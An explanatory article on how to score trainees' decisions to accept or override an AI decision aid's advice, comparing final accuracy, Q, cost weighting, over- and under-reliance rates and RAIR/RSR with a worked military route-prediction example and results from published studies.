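# How to score trainees' decisions to accept or override AI advice

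## What a reliance decision is and what a score must do

An AI decision aid is a program that proposes an answer to a problem and leaves the decision to a person. Doctors use such aids to read scans, and banks use them to judge loan applications. A military staff, the group of officers who prepare plans and assessments for a commander, can use one to predict what an opposing force will do next. A reliance decision is the choice to accept the advice, by giving the AI's answer as the final decision, or to override it, by giving a different answer. No aid is always right, so the skill lies in accepting right advice and overriding wrong advice. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which people often failed to tell right advice from wrong, even when it came with explanations.

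A course that teaches this skill needs a way to score it, and researchers have proposed several. Some methods count correct final decisions, or how often people switch to correct advice and reject wrong advice. Others use signal detection theory (the study of how people tell a signal from noise), compare the trainee with an ideal decision-maker, measure how far a numerical estimate moves toward the advice, or score the probabilities that trainees state. These methods do not all measure the same thing, and some give high scores to a trainee who accepts all advice. Nearly all the evidence comes from crowd workers, students and clinicians, so a military course can use the methods, but the published numbers may not apply to its trainees.

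### The case and its eight patterns

Scoring starts with a case that has a known correct answer. The people who run an exercise can decide beforehand which route the opposing force will take, so a correct answer exists even though the trainee cannot see it. The trainee first answers without help, then sees the AI's advice, then makes a final decision. The first answer, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible patterns.

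*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) matches each of the eight to the names that different groups of researchers use for it. The traditional names, in the last column below, depend only on the advice and the final decision.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final decision | What the trainee did | Traditional name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
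| right | right | right | kept a right answer the AI shared | appropriate reliance |
| right | right | wrong | dropped a right answer the AI shared | under-reliance |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | kept an error the AI shared | over-reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | dropped an error the AI shared | appropriate reliance |
| wrong | right | right | accepted right advice | appropriate reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | overrode right advice | under-reliance |
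| right | wrong | right | overrode wrong advice | appropriate reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | accepted wrong advice | over-reliance |

The labels in the top half of the table are misleading. A trainee who made the same mistake as the AI and stuck to it is labelled over-reliant, even though the advice changed nothing. A trainee who was right all along is credited with appropriate reliance when all they did was read the map well. Casolin and colleagues argue that we can't separate reliance on the AI from a result that would have happened anyway unless we measure what people do unaided. The bottom four rows are the disagreement cases, where the trainee has to choose between two conflicting answers, and they provide most of the information about reliance.

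This split holds for questions with two possible answers. If there are three routes on the map, the trainee and the AI can choose different wrong ones, and accepting the advice then replaces one error with another. Some questions have no answer key. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. A two-page assessment of an enemy commander's intentions would be an example.

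The same invented example illustrates every score, and it is limited to a narrow question. In each of 100 exercise cases, a language-model assistant names one of two routes as the opposing force's likely choice. The trainee's unaided first answer and the assistant's advice are both right in 58 cases. Only the assistant is right in 22, only the trainee is right in 12, and both are wrong in 8. The assistant is therefore right 80 times and the unaided trainee 70 times, and they disagree 34 times.

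Those proportions are plausible. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions about skin lesions, colonoscopies, deepfakes, online reviews, news headlines and the risk of rearrest. People and the AI disagreed in about 33% of cases. The AI was right and the person wrong in 21% of all cases, and the reverse was true in 13%.

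### Reliance is behaviour, trust is an attitude

Much of the older work measured trust with a questionnaire and used the result as a proxy for reliance. Schoeffer and colleagues distinguish reliance, the act of accepting or overriding advice, from trust, an attitude toward the whole system that builds up over time. They argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect the decision. A staff officer with ten minutes left may accept a route from an AI assistant she distrusts, while another who has driven the road may override an assistant he trusts.

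Stated reliance on AI only partly predicts whether people follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they would rely on the AI followed its recommendations more, but the correlation was only .425, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in actual agreement. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports a sharper split among students, who said they distrusted AI systems because of made-up facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics but still relied on them heavily. Its evidence comes from interviews and think-aloud sessions, so it shows that people can rely on AI they distrust, but not how often they do.

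Even if the questionnaire perfectly predicted how often a trainee accepts advice, the instructor would still need to know which advice the trainee accepts. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of competent AI use, rates one trust scale as otherwise useful but similarly notes that a high or low trust score cannot by itself establish good judgement.

Trust is still worth recording, separately from decisions. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a procedure in which the user decides, sees the AI's advice, decides again, learns whether the decision was correct, and then rates their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. An instructor with both the decisions and the ratings can see whether a trainee's trust follows the AI's track record, and whether the trainee's decisions follow that trust.

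### When the trainee sees the advice

That procedure follows the sequential protocol, in which the trainee answers, sees the advice and answers again. In the concurrent protocol, the advice is on the screen from the start and the trainee answers once. Most studies use the sequential protocol (20 of the 22 reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* by Raees and Papangelis (2026)) because it fills in all three columns of the table of patterns. A concurrent record lacks the first column, so the eight patterns reduce to four: right advice accepted or overridden, and wrong advice accepted or overridden.

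This loss can make a trainee who ignores the advice look able to judge it. Suppose a trainee works through the 100 cases using only the map and never reads the advice. His decisions match it in 58 of the 80 cases where the AI is right (72.5%) and in 8 of the 20 where it is wrong (40%). On a concurrent record, he seems fairly good at spotting bad advice, but the gap between the two rates reflects only his skill with maps. A sequential record would show that he accepted the advice in none of the 34 disagreements.

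When nobody records a person's answer before the AI's advice appears, researchers can try to estimate it. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) presents a model that infers this independent judgement. The estimate is a weak substitute when scoring an individual trainee, because the mark would rest on a guess about what the trainee would have said. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, states that when the advice comes first, agreement with it cannot establish that anyone adopted it.

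There are still serious reasons to use the concurrent protocol. Schoeffer and colleagues chose it because many real decisions involve no separate human judgement before the AI's advice, and because people may anchor on their first answer and defend it. Asking for a first answer also changes the behaviour under study. In Yan's experiment, 240 student teachers worked on classroom scenarios. One group of 80 made their judgements before seeing an AI recommendation, and another 80 made theirs after. When the recommendation was misleading, the odds of a fully correct answer were about 1.9 times higher for those who judged first. When the recommendation was good, judging first made no statistically clear difference, though the estimate suggested a small loss, which the study was not large enough to rule out.

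In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 86 participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person. In one condition the AI's advice came with the photographs, and in another it appeared only if the participant's first answer contradicted it. The second arrangement cut the share of trials in which people overrode right advice from 5.58% to 4.01%, and the share in which they accepted wrong advice from 2.12% to 0.9%. But in a further 1.92% of trials the participant had made the same mistake as the AI, so no advice appeared and the mistake stood. Overall accuracy in the two conditions did not differ significantly. The eight cases in the worked example where the trainee and the AI are both wrong are errors of this type, and no score based on disagreements will detect them.

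A trainee's score applies only to the protocol that produced it. Someone who resists bad advice after writing down their own answer may do worse when they see the advice first.

### Five trainees

Every score is applied to the same five imagined trainees. The trainees give identical first answers and keep them whenever the assistant agrees, so they differ only in how they respond to the 34 disagreements.

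| Trainee | Right advice accepted (of 22) | Wrong advice accepted (of 12) | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 12 | accepts everything |
| B | 0 | 0 | accepts nothing |
| C | 11 | 6 | accepts half, at random |
| D | 18 | 3 | accepts often, with judgement |
| E | 11 | 1 | accepts seldom, with judgement |

A shows blanket trust, B shows blanket distrust, and C decides as if at random. None of them lets the evidence in a case affect the decision. Only D and E show discrimination, which means accepting advice more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong. D accepts 82% of the right advice and 25% of the wrong advice, while E accepts 50% and 8%. Discrimination is separate from acceptance tendency, which is how readily a trainee accepts advice overall. D accepts the advice in 21 of the 34 disagreements and E in 12.

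E is plainly better than C because E accepted just as much right advice and far less wrong advice. D accepted seven more pieces of right advice than E but also two more pieces of wrong advice, so which of them is better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

To tell right advice from wrong, a trainee needs a cue that is related to whether the AI is right. In the example, a visible cue, such as whether the AI's answer draws on a recent sighting, splits the 34 disagreements into two groups. The cue is favourable in 20 cases, and the AI is right in 19 of them. In the other 14 cases, the AI is right in 3. No trainee in the example accepts all the advice in the first group and overrides all of it in the second, but one who did would accept 19 pieces of right advice and 1 of wrong, a better result than either D's or E's.

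Real people do much worse. In the datasets of Berger and colleagues, participants who disagreed with the AI adopted its advice 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, a participant would accept right advice in about seven of the 22 invented cases that offer it and wrong advice in about two of the other 12, which puts the average participant somewhere between B and E.

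### Two tests and three uses

A score should rise with discrimination, meaning that the trainee accepts more of the right advice and no more of the wrong, or less of the wrong and no less of the right. It should not rise merely because the trainee accepts more advice of both kinds.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how a measure can obscure whether people are telling right advice from wrong. Adding written explanations to the AI's advice raised "appropriate reliance", which counts right advice followed and wrong advice overridden, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The gain did not seem to come from better discrimination, since people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The paper warns against reading the result as evidence that explanations help people make this distinction.

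The second test is whether the score gives no credit for blanket trust or blanket distrust. A, B and C should all receive the value that stands for no skill. This matters in a military setting because, according to *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023), highly automated military applications are among those where people may not understand the system and may fall back on relying on it indiscriminately. A score can pass the first test and fail this one if it rises with discrimination but already gives blanket trust a high value.

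No score can measure discrimination, the ability to tell good advice from bad, if the advice is correct in every case. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people two well-known puzzles, with ChatGPT's help for some of them. Those who could answer first and consult ChatGPT afterwards got 67% right, against 49% for those who had its help from the start. But ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so a participant who copied them all would have scored 100%. The result is evidence about getting people to use good advice, but not about discrimination.

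How much a failed test matters depends on what the score is for. Feedback has to show the trainee what to change, and two numbers may do this better than one. Telling B that he overrode all 22 pieces of correct advice is useful even if he scores well on another measure. A grade is used to compare trainees with each other or with a pass mark, so it needs a common set of cases and enough of them. At the rates in the example, a 20-case exercise would contain about seven disagreements, and the AI would be wrong in only two or three of them, so one lucky guess could decide who passes.

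A score used as an incentive must meet even stricter demands, because trainees know the rule and adjust their decisions to it. A grade announced in advance is also an incentive, even if the instructor doesn't intend it as one. Kokje and colleagues promised a bonus to the top tenth of their participants while the AI was right on 92.5% of the face pairs. Copying every answer would have earned a score just below the 93.17% average in their best condition. To guard against copying, they included one obvious item in each block, in which the AI called a man's face and a woman's face a match. This catches people who copy without looking, but not those who look, see no glaring error, and copy anyway.

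## Accuracy of the final decision

Final accuracy is the share of cases in which the decision made after the advice is correct. An instructor needs only the final decisions and the answer key to compute it. For instance, D kept the 58 right answers that the assistant agreed with, accepted right advice in 18 cases and overrode wrong advice in 9, for a total of 85 correct decisions.

Accuracy within disagreement is the share of final decisions that are correct among the 34 disagreements. It leaves out the 66 agreements. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also rejects agreement as evidence of reliance.

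| Trainee | Correct decisions in the 34 disagreements | Accuracy within disagreement | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (accepts everything) | 22 | 65% | 80% |
| B (accepts nothing) | 12 | 35% | 70% |
| C (accepts half, at random) | 17 | 50% | 75% |
| D (accepts often, with judgement) | 27 | 79% | 85% |
| E (accepts seldom, with judgement) | 22 | 65% | 80% |

Both measures pass the first test, since a trainee who accepts more right advice and no more wrong advice always scores higher. Both fail the second, because A, who never looked at the evidence, ties with E, who rejected 11 of the 12 pieces of wrong advice. E also rejected 11 pieces of right advice, so the gains and losses cancel. Leaving out the agreements spreads the scores further apart, but it can't change the ranking of trainees who gave the same first answers.

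### What the acceptance rate does to accuracy

Schoeffer and colleagues work out how final accuracy depends on the acceptance rate, here the share of all final decisions that match the advice. They assume a concurrent protocol, questions with two possible answers, and an AI that does better than a coin toss. Every decision then falls into one of four groups. Correct adherence means accepting right advice, and wrong adherence means accepting wrong advice. Correct overriding means rejecting wrong advice, and wrong overriding means rejecting right advice. As shares of all cases, the four add up to 100%, and they combine as follows:

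- AI accuracy = correct adherence + wrong overriding
- Final accuracy = correct adherence + correct overriding

Subtracting one line from the other gives a useful result:

- Final accuracy − AI accuracy = correct overriding − wrong overriding

A person therefore outscores the assistant only by overriding wrong advice more often than right advice. D overrode 9 pieces of wrong advice and 4 pieces of right advice, and finished five points above the assistant. A overrode nothing, so A's score is the same as the assistant's.

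Schoeffer and colleagues define complementarity as final decisions that are better than the AI's alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use a stricter definition, under which the final decisions must be better than both the AI's and the unaided person's. In the example, only D achieves complementarity. The two definitions give the same result there because the assistant, at 80%, is more accurate than the unaided trainee, at 70%.

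The main example in Schoeffer and colleagues' paper is an AI that is right in seven cases out of ten. Accepting all of its advice gives an accuracy of 70%, and overriding all of it gives 30%. A person who accepts seven of the ten answers can score anywhere from 40% to 100%. They score 100% if they accept exactly the seven right answers, and 40% if all three overrides fall on right answers, because they then accept four right answers and three wrong ones. The table applies the paper's formulas to other acceptance rates.

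| Acceptance rate | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy | Expected accuracy with no discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 50% | 38% |
| 50% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| 70% | 40% | 100% | 58% |
| 90% | 60% | 80% | 66% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

If an AI is 70% accurate, a trainee who accepts 40% of its advice or less cannot be more accurate than the AI, however well they choose which advice to accept. For a 90%-accurate AI, the limit rises to 80%, so a trainee who overrides more than 20% of its answers will always be less accurate than the AI.

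The same accuracy can also come from different behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine a group that accepts half the advice at random and reaches 50% accuracy. One kind of explanation lowers the acceptance rate to 30% and raises accuracy to 60%, the best possible at that rate. Another raises the acceptance rate to 90% and also gives 60% accuracy, the worst possible at that rate. An instructor who looked only at accuracy would rate the two explanations equally.

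To separate how well people rely from how much, Schoeffer and colleagues propose a measure called Q. It gives the position of the final accuracy within the range possible at that acceptance rate:

- Q = (final accuracy − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Q is 1 for the best possible choices and 0 for the worst, but for a person who can't tell correct advice from incorrect advice, it varies with how often they accept. With the 70% AI, the expected accuracies in the table give a Q of 0.7 at 20% acceptance, 0.5 at 50%, and 0.3 at 70% or 90%, so a trainee who guesses can raise Q by accepting less. At 100% acceptance the range shrinks to a single point, so Q is undefined and A gets no score. The formula for the range includes the AI's accuracy, although Schoeffer and colleagues recommend Q for comparing studies because they consider it independent of that accuracy.

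In the worked example, Q oddly ranks B, who ignored every piece of advice, above E. B's final decisions match the advice only in the 66 agreements. At that acceptance rate, accuracy can range from 46% to 86%, so B's 70% gives a Q of 0.60. E's final decisions match the advice in 78 cases, where the range is 58% to 98%, so E's 80% gives a Q of 0.55. B scores higher because a concurrent record includes the cases B got right by reading the map.

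### Why a better AI makes blanket trust harder to beat

A trainee who cannot tell correct advice from incorrect advice gains accuracy by accepting more of it, and the gain is larger when the AI is more accurate. Each ten-point rise in the acceptance rate adds four points of expected accuracy with the 70% AI and eight with a 90% AI. In a sequential record, moving from never accepting the advice to always accepting it changes final accuracy by the AI's accuracy minus the trainee's own, which is why A scores ten points more than B.

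Suppose the assistant improves to 95% while the unaided trainee stays at 70%. Out of 100 cases, the assistant alone might now be right in 27, the trainee alone in 2, and both in 68. If D still accepts 82% of the right advice and 25% of the wrong, D's final accuracy is about 92%. D distinguishes right advice from wrong as well as before, but now scores lower than A, who reaches 95% by accepting all advice without reading the case. At those acceptance rates, D scores higher than A only if the assistant is right in fewer than about four in five of the cases where only one of the assistant and the unaided trainee is right.

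People who can override an AI's advice can still make less accurate decisions than the AI alone. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed a study by Liu, Lai and Tan in which the AI was right about 67% of the time. Participants who saw static explanations followed 85.9% of the advice and scored 61.5%, so they would have done better by accepting all of it. They overrode right advice in 10.0% of all cases and wrong advice in 4.1%, roughly what random overriding would produce.

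In a short exercise, a trainee can beat the AI by luck, so beating it doesn't prove skill. If the AI gets seven of ten cases right, a trainee who overrides one answer at random and accepts the rest has a 30% chance of beating it, because three of the ten answers are wrong. This can also happen in longer exercises. Schoeffer and colleagues put the chance of beating the AI by luck at 31.4% for 100 cases, a 60%-accurate AI and 95% acceptance.

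### Is always accepting sometimes right?

There are still serious reasons to score trainees on accuracy. A unit that has to block a road needs the right road, and a correct decision is equally useful whether the officer worked it out or copied it. Schemmer and colleagues report the view of Wang and colleagues that if automation is 99% reliable and a person is right half the time, the person should always rely on the automation. They also report Talone's definition of appropriate reliance as the pattern of behaviour most likely to give the best team performance. On this view, A's tie with E is not a flaw in the score, because the two made equally good decisions, and A probably made them faster.

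*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) also argues that whether a decision turns out to be correct depends partly on luck. For example, a person who has historically been right 60% of the time may be unsure and accept advice from an AI that has been right 99.999% of the time, but this time the advice is wrong. Scoring the decision against the answer key makes it over-reliance, though accepting was plainly sensible. The same problem arises when two loan applications look identical and the AI gives the same advice on both, but only one borrower repays. The paper therefore prefers to judge the strategy, and calls reliance appropriate when a person accepts advice from an AI that they can expect to do better than they would. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) similarly define appropriate reliance as relying on the system where it is more accurate than humans.

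Schemmer and colleagues accept that if an AI's errors follow no pattern that a person could detect, people should always follow the AI when it is better than they are on average and never when it is worse. A course would then need to teach only the AI's track record. But many errors are systematic, and a person who recognises the pattern can do better than by always or never following the AI. *In Search of Verifiability* gives the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can fail in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. The paper also concedes that people who defer to the AI based only on its past performance can never outperform it.

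The dispute depends on whether the trainee has any way to detect the errors. In the example, the visible cue lets the trainee detect some of them. A trainee who accepted the advice whenever the cue was favourable, and overrode it otherwise, would reach 88%, eight points more than A. The 99% accuracy of Wang's machine is a good reason to automate a decision, but it is no reason to think that a trainee who copies the machine's answers has learned anything.

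A trainee who accepts all of the AI's advice, as A does, also becomes less accurate when the AI does. If the opposing force changed its habits, there might be 12 cases where only the AI was right and 22 where only the trainee was, the reverse of the original figures. A's accuracy would fall from 80% to 70%. D, accepting right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, would still score about 84%. An exercise in which the AI always performs well can't show this difference, so a high accuracy score there is weak evidence of how the trainee will do when the AI performs badly.

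### When one error costs more than the other

Accuracy counts every wrong decision equally, but a staff may consider some errors worse than others. Suppose that accepting the assistant's answer means committing the reserve at once, while overriding it means waiting. Accepting wrong advice would then leave the reserve on the wrong road, whereas overriding correct advice would only delay it.

Suppose overriding right advice carries a loss of 1 and accepting wrong advice carries a loss of k. If the chance that the AI is right is p, accepting has an expected loss of k(1 − p) and overriding has an expected loss of p. Accepting therefore has the lower expected loss when k(1 − p) < p, or equivalently when p > k/(k + 1). With equal losses, the threshold is 50%. With k = 4 it is 80%, so a trainee who thinks the advice is 70% likely to be right should override it.

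| Trainee | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice overridden | Cost if k = 1 | Cost if k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0 | 12 | 48 |
| B | 0 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| C | 6 | 11 | 17 | 35 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 7 | 16 |
| E | 1 | 11 | 12 | 15 |

These penalties cover only the disagreements. The eight errors that trainee and assistant share would add the same amount to every row. If all errors are penalized equally, D does best, but E does better than D once k exceeds 3.5. The instructor therefore has to choose k and tell the trainees before the exercise, so they know how cautious to be.

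Cost weighting handles the trade-off between the errors well, but it still gives different scores to trainees who all lack discrimination. At k = 4, B's blanket distrust has less than half the cost of A's blanket trust. This is because the assistant is right in only 65% of the disagreements, below the 80% threshold, so a trainee with no other information should override everything. A, B and C have the same cost only when k is 22/12, about 1.8, which depends on the mix of cases and not on the consequences of the errors for a unit. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) takes the analysis further by using a payoff benchmark to distinguish losses caused by relying too much or too little from those caused by poor discrimination.

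Schoeffer and colleagues suggest another way to weight the errors, using the F-score from machine learning, which combines the share of accepted advice that is right with the share of right advice that the person accepts. A version called F0.5 gives more weight to avoiding wrong advice. On the full 100 cases, however, all five trainees score between 0.83 and 0.89 on F0.5. Its weights also aren't based on any stated measure of how serious each error is, so an instructor who knows how serious the errors are does better to weight them directly.

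### What studies report

Accuracy is the most common measure in the review by Raees and Papangelis, used in 16 of its 22 studies, while accuracy within disagreement is used in 5. Accuracy is probably even more common in the field as a whole, because the review excluded studies with no other objective measure of appropriate reliance. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, on tasks such as judging hotel reviews, identifying birds and approving loans, and none of the listed tasks is military.

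Thirteen of the studies report over-reliance and eight report under-reliance. In their simplest form these rates ignore the first answer:

- Over-reliance rate = the share of AI-wrong cases in which the final decision follows the advice
- Under-reliance rate = the share of AI-right cases in which it does not

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) shows why it helps to look at wrong advice separately. In a pilot study, 121 people judged 12 loan applications with advice from an AI that was right on eight. Participants who also saw the predicted profit or loss from each choice tended to follow the AI more, especially when it was wrong. Jakubik and colleagues call the findings preliminary.

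The rates don't account for the first answer, so they also include errors that the AI did not cause. B never changed an answer but has an over-reliance rate of 40%, because B's final decision matches the advice in 8 of the 20 cases where the AI was wrong. D's rate is 55%, although D accepted only three of the 12 pieces of wrong advice that contradicted a right first answer.

The two rates also explain why final accuracy favors blanket trust. In the example, the assistant is wrong in 20% of cases and right in 80%, so the share of wrong final decisions equals 20% of the over-reliance rate plus 80% of the under-reliance rate. For D, that gives 11 + 4 = 15 wrong decisions per 100. Each percentage point of under-reliance lowers accuracy four times as much as a point of over-reliance, and with a 95%-accurate AI it would lower accuracy 19 times as much.

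Reporting the over-reliance rate without the under-reliance rate, as five of the studies in the review do, creates the opposite problem. In the worked example, trainee B, who rejects all advice, would rank best of the five trainees on that rate.

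## Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

To leave out errors that the AI did not cause, such as those behind B's over-reliance rate, Schemmer and colleagues use the trainee's first answer to decide which cases count. They propose two scores, both of which run from 0 to 1:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the trainee switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one / all cases where the trainee was first wrong and the AI right
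- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the trainee kept a right answer against the AI's wrong one / all cases where the trainee was first right and the AI wrong

In the 22 cases where only the assistant was right, D switched 18 times, so D's RAIR is 18/22, or 0.82. In the 12 cases where only D was right, D kept the right answer 9 times, so D's RSR is 9/12, or 0.75.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the trainee's first answer matches the AI's advice. If the trainee keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves. If the trainee changes it, they have dropped an answer that the AI shared, and Schemmer and colleagues doubt that this is reliance.

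| Trainee | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| A (accepts everything) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B (accepts nothing) | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| C (accepts half, at random) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D (accepts often, with judgement) | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| E (accepts seldom, with judgement) | 0.50 | 0.92 |

Neither score can serve as a grade on its own, because A gets a perfect RAIR by accepting all advice and B gets a perfect RSR by rejecting all of it. Together, the scores distinguish trainees much better. C and E have the same RAIR, but E's RSR is far higher, a difference that also shows in their final accuracy. The pair also separates A from E, which final accuracy does not. When the assistant improved to 95% accuracy, D's final accuracy fell below A's, but D's RAIR and RSR would not change, because D still accepts right and wrong advice at the same rates.

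### The hotel-review experiment

Schemmer and colleagues tried the scores on 200 people recruited online and analysed the answers of 199. Each participant read 16 hotel reviews, judged whether each was genuine or fake, saw the AI's verdict and judged again. About half also saw an explanation that highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. The AI was 86% accurate on reviews of this kind, but the researchers picked eight reviews that it had judged correctly and eight that it had got wrong. Otherwise there would have been too little wrong advice to measure RSR.

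RAIR rose from 29.6% without explanations to 38.9% with them (p = 0.05). RSR went from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that explanations can reduce under-reliance, and they take the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

That second conclusion is doubtful. The task had two answers, so a participant who didn't keep a right answer must have accepted wrong advice. Without explanations, participants accepted 28.1% of the wrong advice that contradicted them and 29.6% of the right advice that did. They rejected about 70% of it whether it was right or wrong, so the high RSR came from a general reluctance to accept advice. With explanations, the two rates were 30.6% and 38.9%, which suggests some ability to tell right advice from wrong.

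Schemmer and colleagues argue that explanations did more than make people accept more advice, because otherwise RSR would have fallen. But if acceptance had risen by nine points for correct and incorrect advice alike, RSR would have dropped by nine points, and their test of the change in RSR (t = 0.61) is too imprecise to exclude a drop of that size. The participants also had little basis for their decisions, since they were right only about 55% of the time unaided, when chance is 50%.

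Another result from the experiment fits this reading. Participants who reported more trust in the AI had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. They accepted more correct advice and more incorrect advice, so trust affected acceptance tendency, and a course that raised trust would raise RAIR but lower RSR.

### A rising RSR can hide worse judgement

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* shows how misleading a single score can be. In the study, 46 people decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each person worked through 60 cases with each of two AI models. One model was trained on equal numbers of patients with each disease. The other was trained mostly on dengue patients and diagnosed dengue far too often. The researchers again chose the cases so that half of each model's advice was right.

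With the balanced model, the average RAIR was 0.55 and the average RSR was 0.58. With the unbalanced model, RAIR fell to 0.12 and RSR rose to 0.75. People took up right advice from the unbalanced model about one time in eight, and gave up a right answer one time in four when its advice was wrong. An instructor who looked only at RSR would wrongly conclude that they had handled the biased model better. The paper suggests that some participants noticed the bias and stopped relying on the model altogether. Several had an RSR of 1, and some of these also had a RAIR of 0, as B did.

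The same people produced both sets of scores. The two models were equally accurate on the cases those people saw and differed only in their pattern of errors. So RAIR and RSR describe how a person did with a particular AI on particular cases, and an instructor can't treat them as fixed traits of the trainee.

### Merging the two scores

A grade or a ranking needs a single number, but Schemmer and colleagues keep RAIR and RSR separate. Their yes-or-no test of complementarity can't rank the trainees either, because only D passes it and E fails along with A, B and C.

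*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* instead classifies participants as "collaborative" if both scores exceed 0.33, which it treats as chance with three possible diseases. By that standard, 20 of the 46 participants were collaborative with the balanced model and none with the unbalanced one. But a person who accepted half of all advice at random would score about 0.5 on both and also count as collaborative.

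Three simple formulas do no better on the five trainees. The first averages the two scores, weighting each by its number of cases. The second multiplies them. The third, RAIR/(1 − RSR), divides the acceptance rate for right advice by the acceptance rate for wrong advice.

| Trainee | Weighted average | Product | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.00 | undefined |
| C | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
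| D | 0.79 | 0.61 | 3.3 |
| E | 0.65 | 0.46 | 6.0 |

The weighted average is again accuracy within disagreement, so A ties with E. The product correctly gives A and B a score of 0, but it also gives C a positive score for guessing. The ratio is the most promising of the three because it gives both A and C a 1, the value that indicates no discrimination.

The ratio comes from research on language models. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people advice from GPT-4o on two reasoning questions from the US law school admission test, each with five possible answers, and on the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two glass jars. Participants answered before and after seeing the advice. One group saw plain advice. A second saw it with a disclaimer that they should verify it, a third saw it with highlighting on words with high model uncertainty, and a fourth saw an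 argument without the final answer.

On the law school questions, plain advice gave a RAIR of 0.66, an RSR of 0.44 and a ratio of 1.17. The disclaimer raised RAIR to 0.71, RSR to 0.56 and the ratio to 1.62 (p = 0.04). Highlighting and the missing answer raised RSR to just over 0.6 but came with a lower RAIR, and neither changed the ratio by a statistically significant amount. The ratio worked as it should here, because it rose significantly only with the disclaimer, the one change that seemed to help people with both right and wrong advice.

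Bo and colleagues define RSR more loosely than Schemmer and colleagues do. Their questions have five options, so a participant and the model can give different wrong answers, and they credit the participant for keeping their own. They reason that switching would not have helped and that people learn more by thinking for themselves. Participants got only 36% of these questions right unaided, so such cases were probably common. An RSR from this study can't be compared directly with one from the hotel reviews.

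The ratio's main fault is that it favours reluctance to accept advice. It cannot exceed 1/(1 − RSR), so D, who accepted three pieces of wrong advice, could not score above 4.0 even by accepting all 22 pieces of right advice. E scores 6.0 despite overriding half the right advice. The same effect appears in real data from the jar estimates. A person can move part of the way toward an advised number, so Bo and colleagues tried three rules for how much of the distance counts as acceptance. Each row below uses the same answers, all from the group with plain advice.

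| Share of the distance that counts as acceptance | RAIR | RSR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than 1% | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.07 |
| more than 50% | 0.80 | 0.39 | 1.32 |
| more than 99% | 0.47 | 0.68 | 1.45 |

Under the middle rule, people accepted helpful advice 19 percentage points more often than unhelpful advice. Under the strictest rule, the gap shrinks to 15 points but the ratio keeps rising, because the rule counts fewer decisions as acceptance.

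The ratio is also unstable when computed for a single trainee. If E had accepted one more piece of wrong advice, the ratio would have halved to 3.0. If E had accepted none, the denominator would have been zero. Bo and colleagues computed the ratio for groups of about 100 people, where a single decision matters much less. Adding RAIR and RSR instead avoids both faults, since A, B and C all get 1. Youden's J is that sum minus one.

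### Trainees are marked on different cases

The two measures have a deeper weakness, however an instructor combines them. The trainee's own mistakes determine which cases count. Suppose an experienced officer works through the same 100 cases and gets 90 right unaided. There might then be 6 cases where only the assistant is right and 16 where only the officer is. Her RAIR depends on those 6 cases, so each decision moves it by 17 points, while each of D's decisions moves D's RAIR by less than 5.

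The six are also likely to be hard, since an experienced officer got them wrong. D's 22 probably include some that D got wrong through inexperience and would correct as soon as the assistant pointed to the right road. If both have a RAIR of about 0.82, the officer may well be the better judge of advice. The same problem can affect one trainee's scores over a course. As her map reading improves, she gets the easy cases right on her first answer, so they drop out of her RAIR and the hard ones stay. Her score could therefore fall while she gets better. Because first answers decide which cases count, a trainee can also change the set by answering wrongly on purpose.

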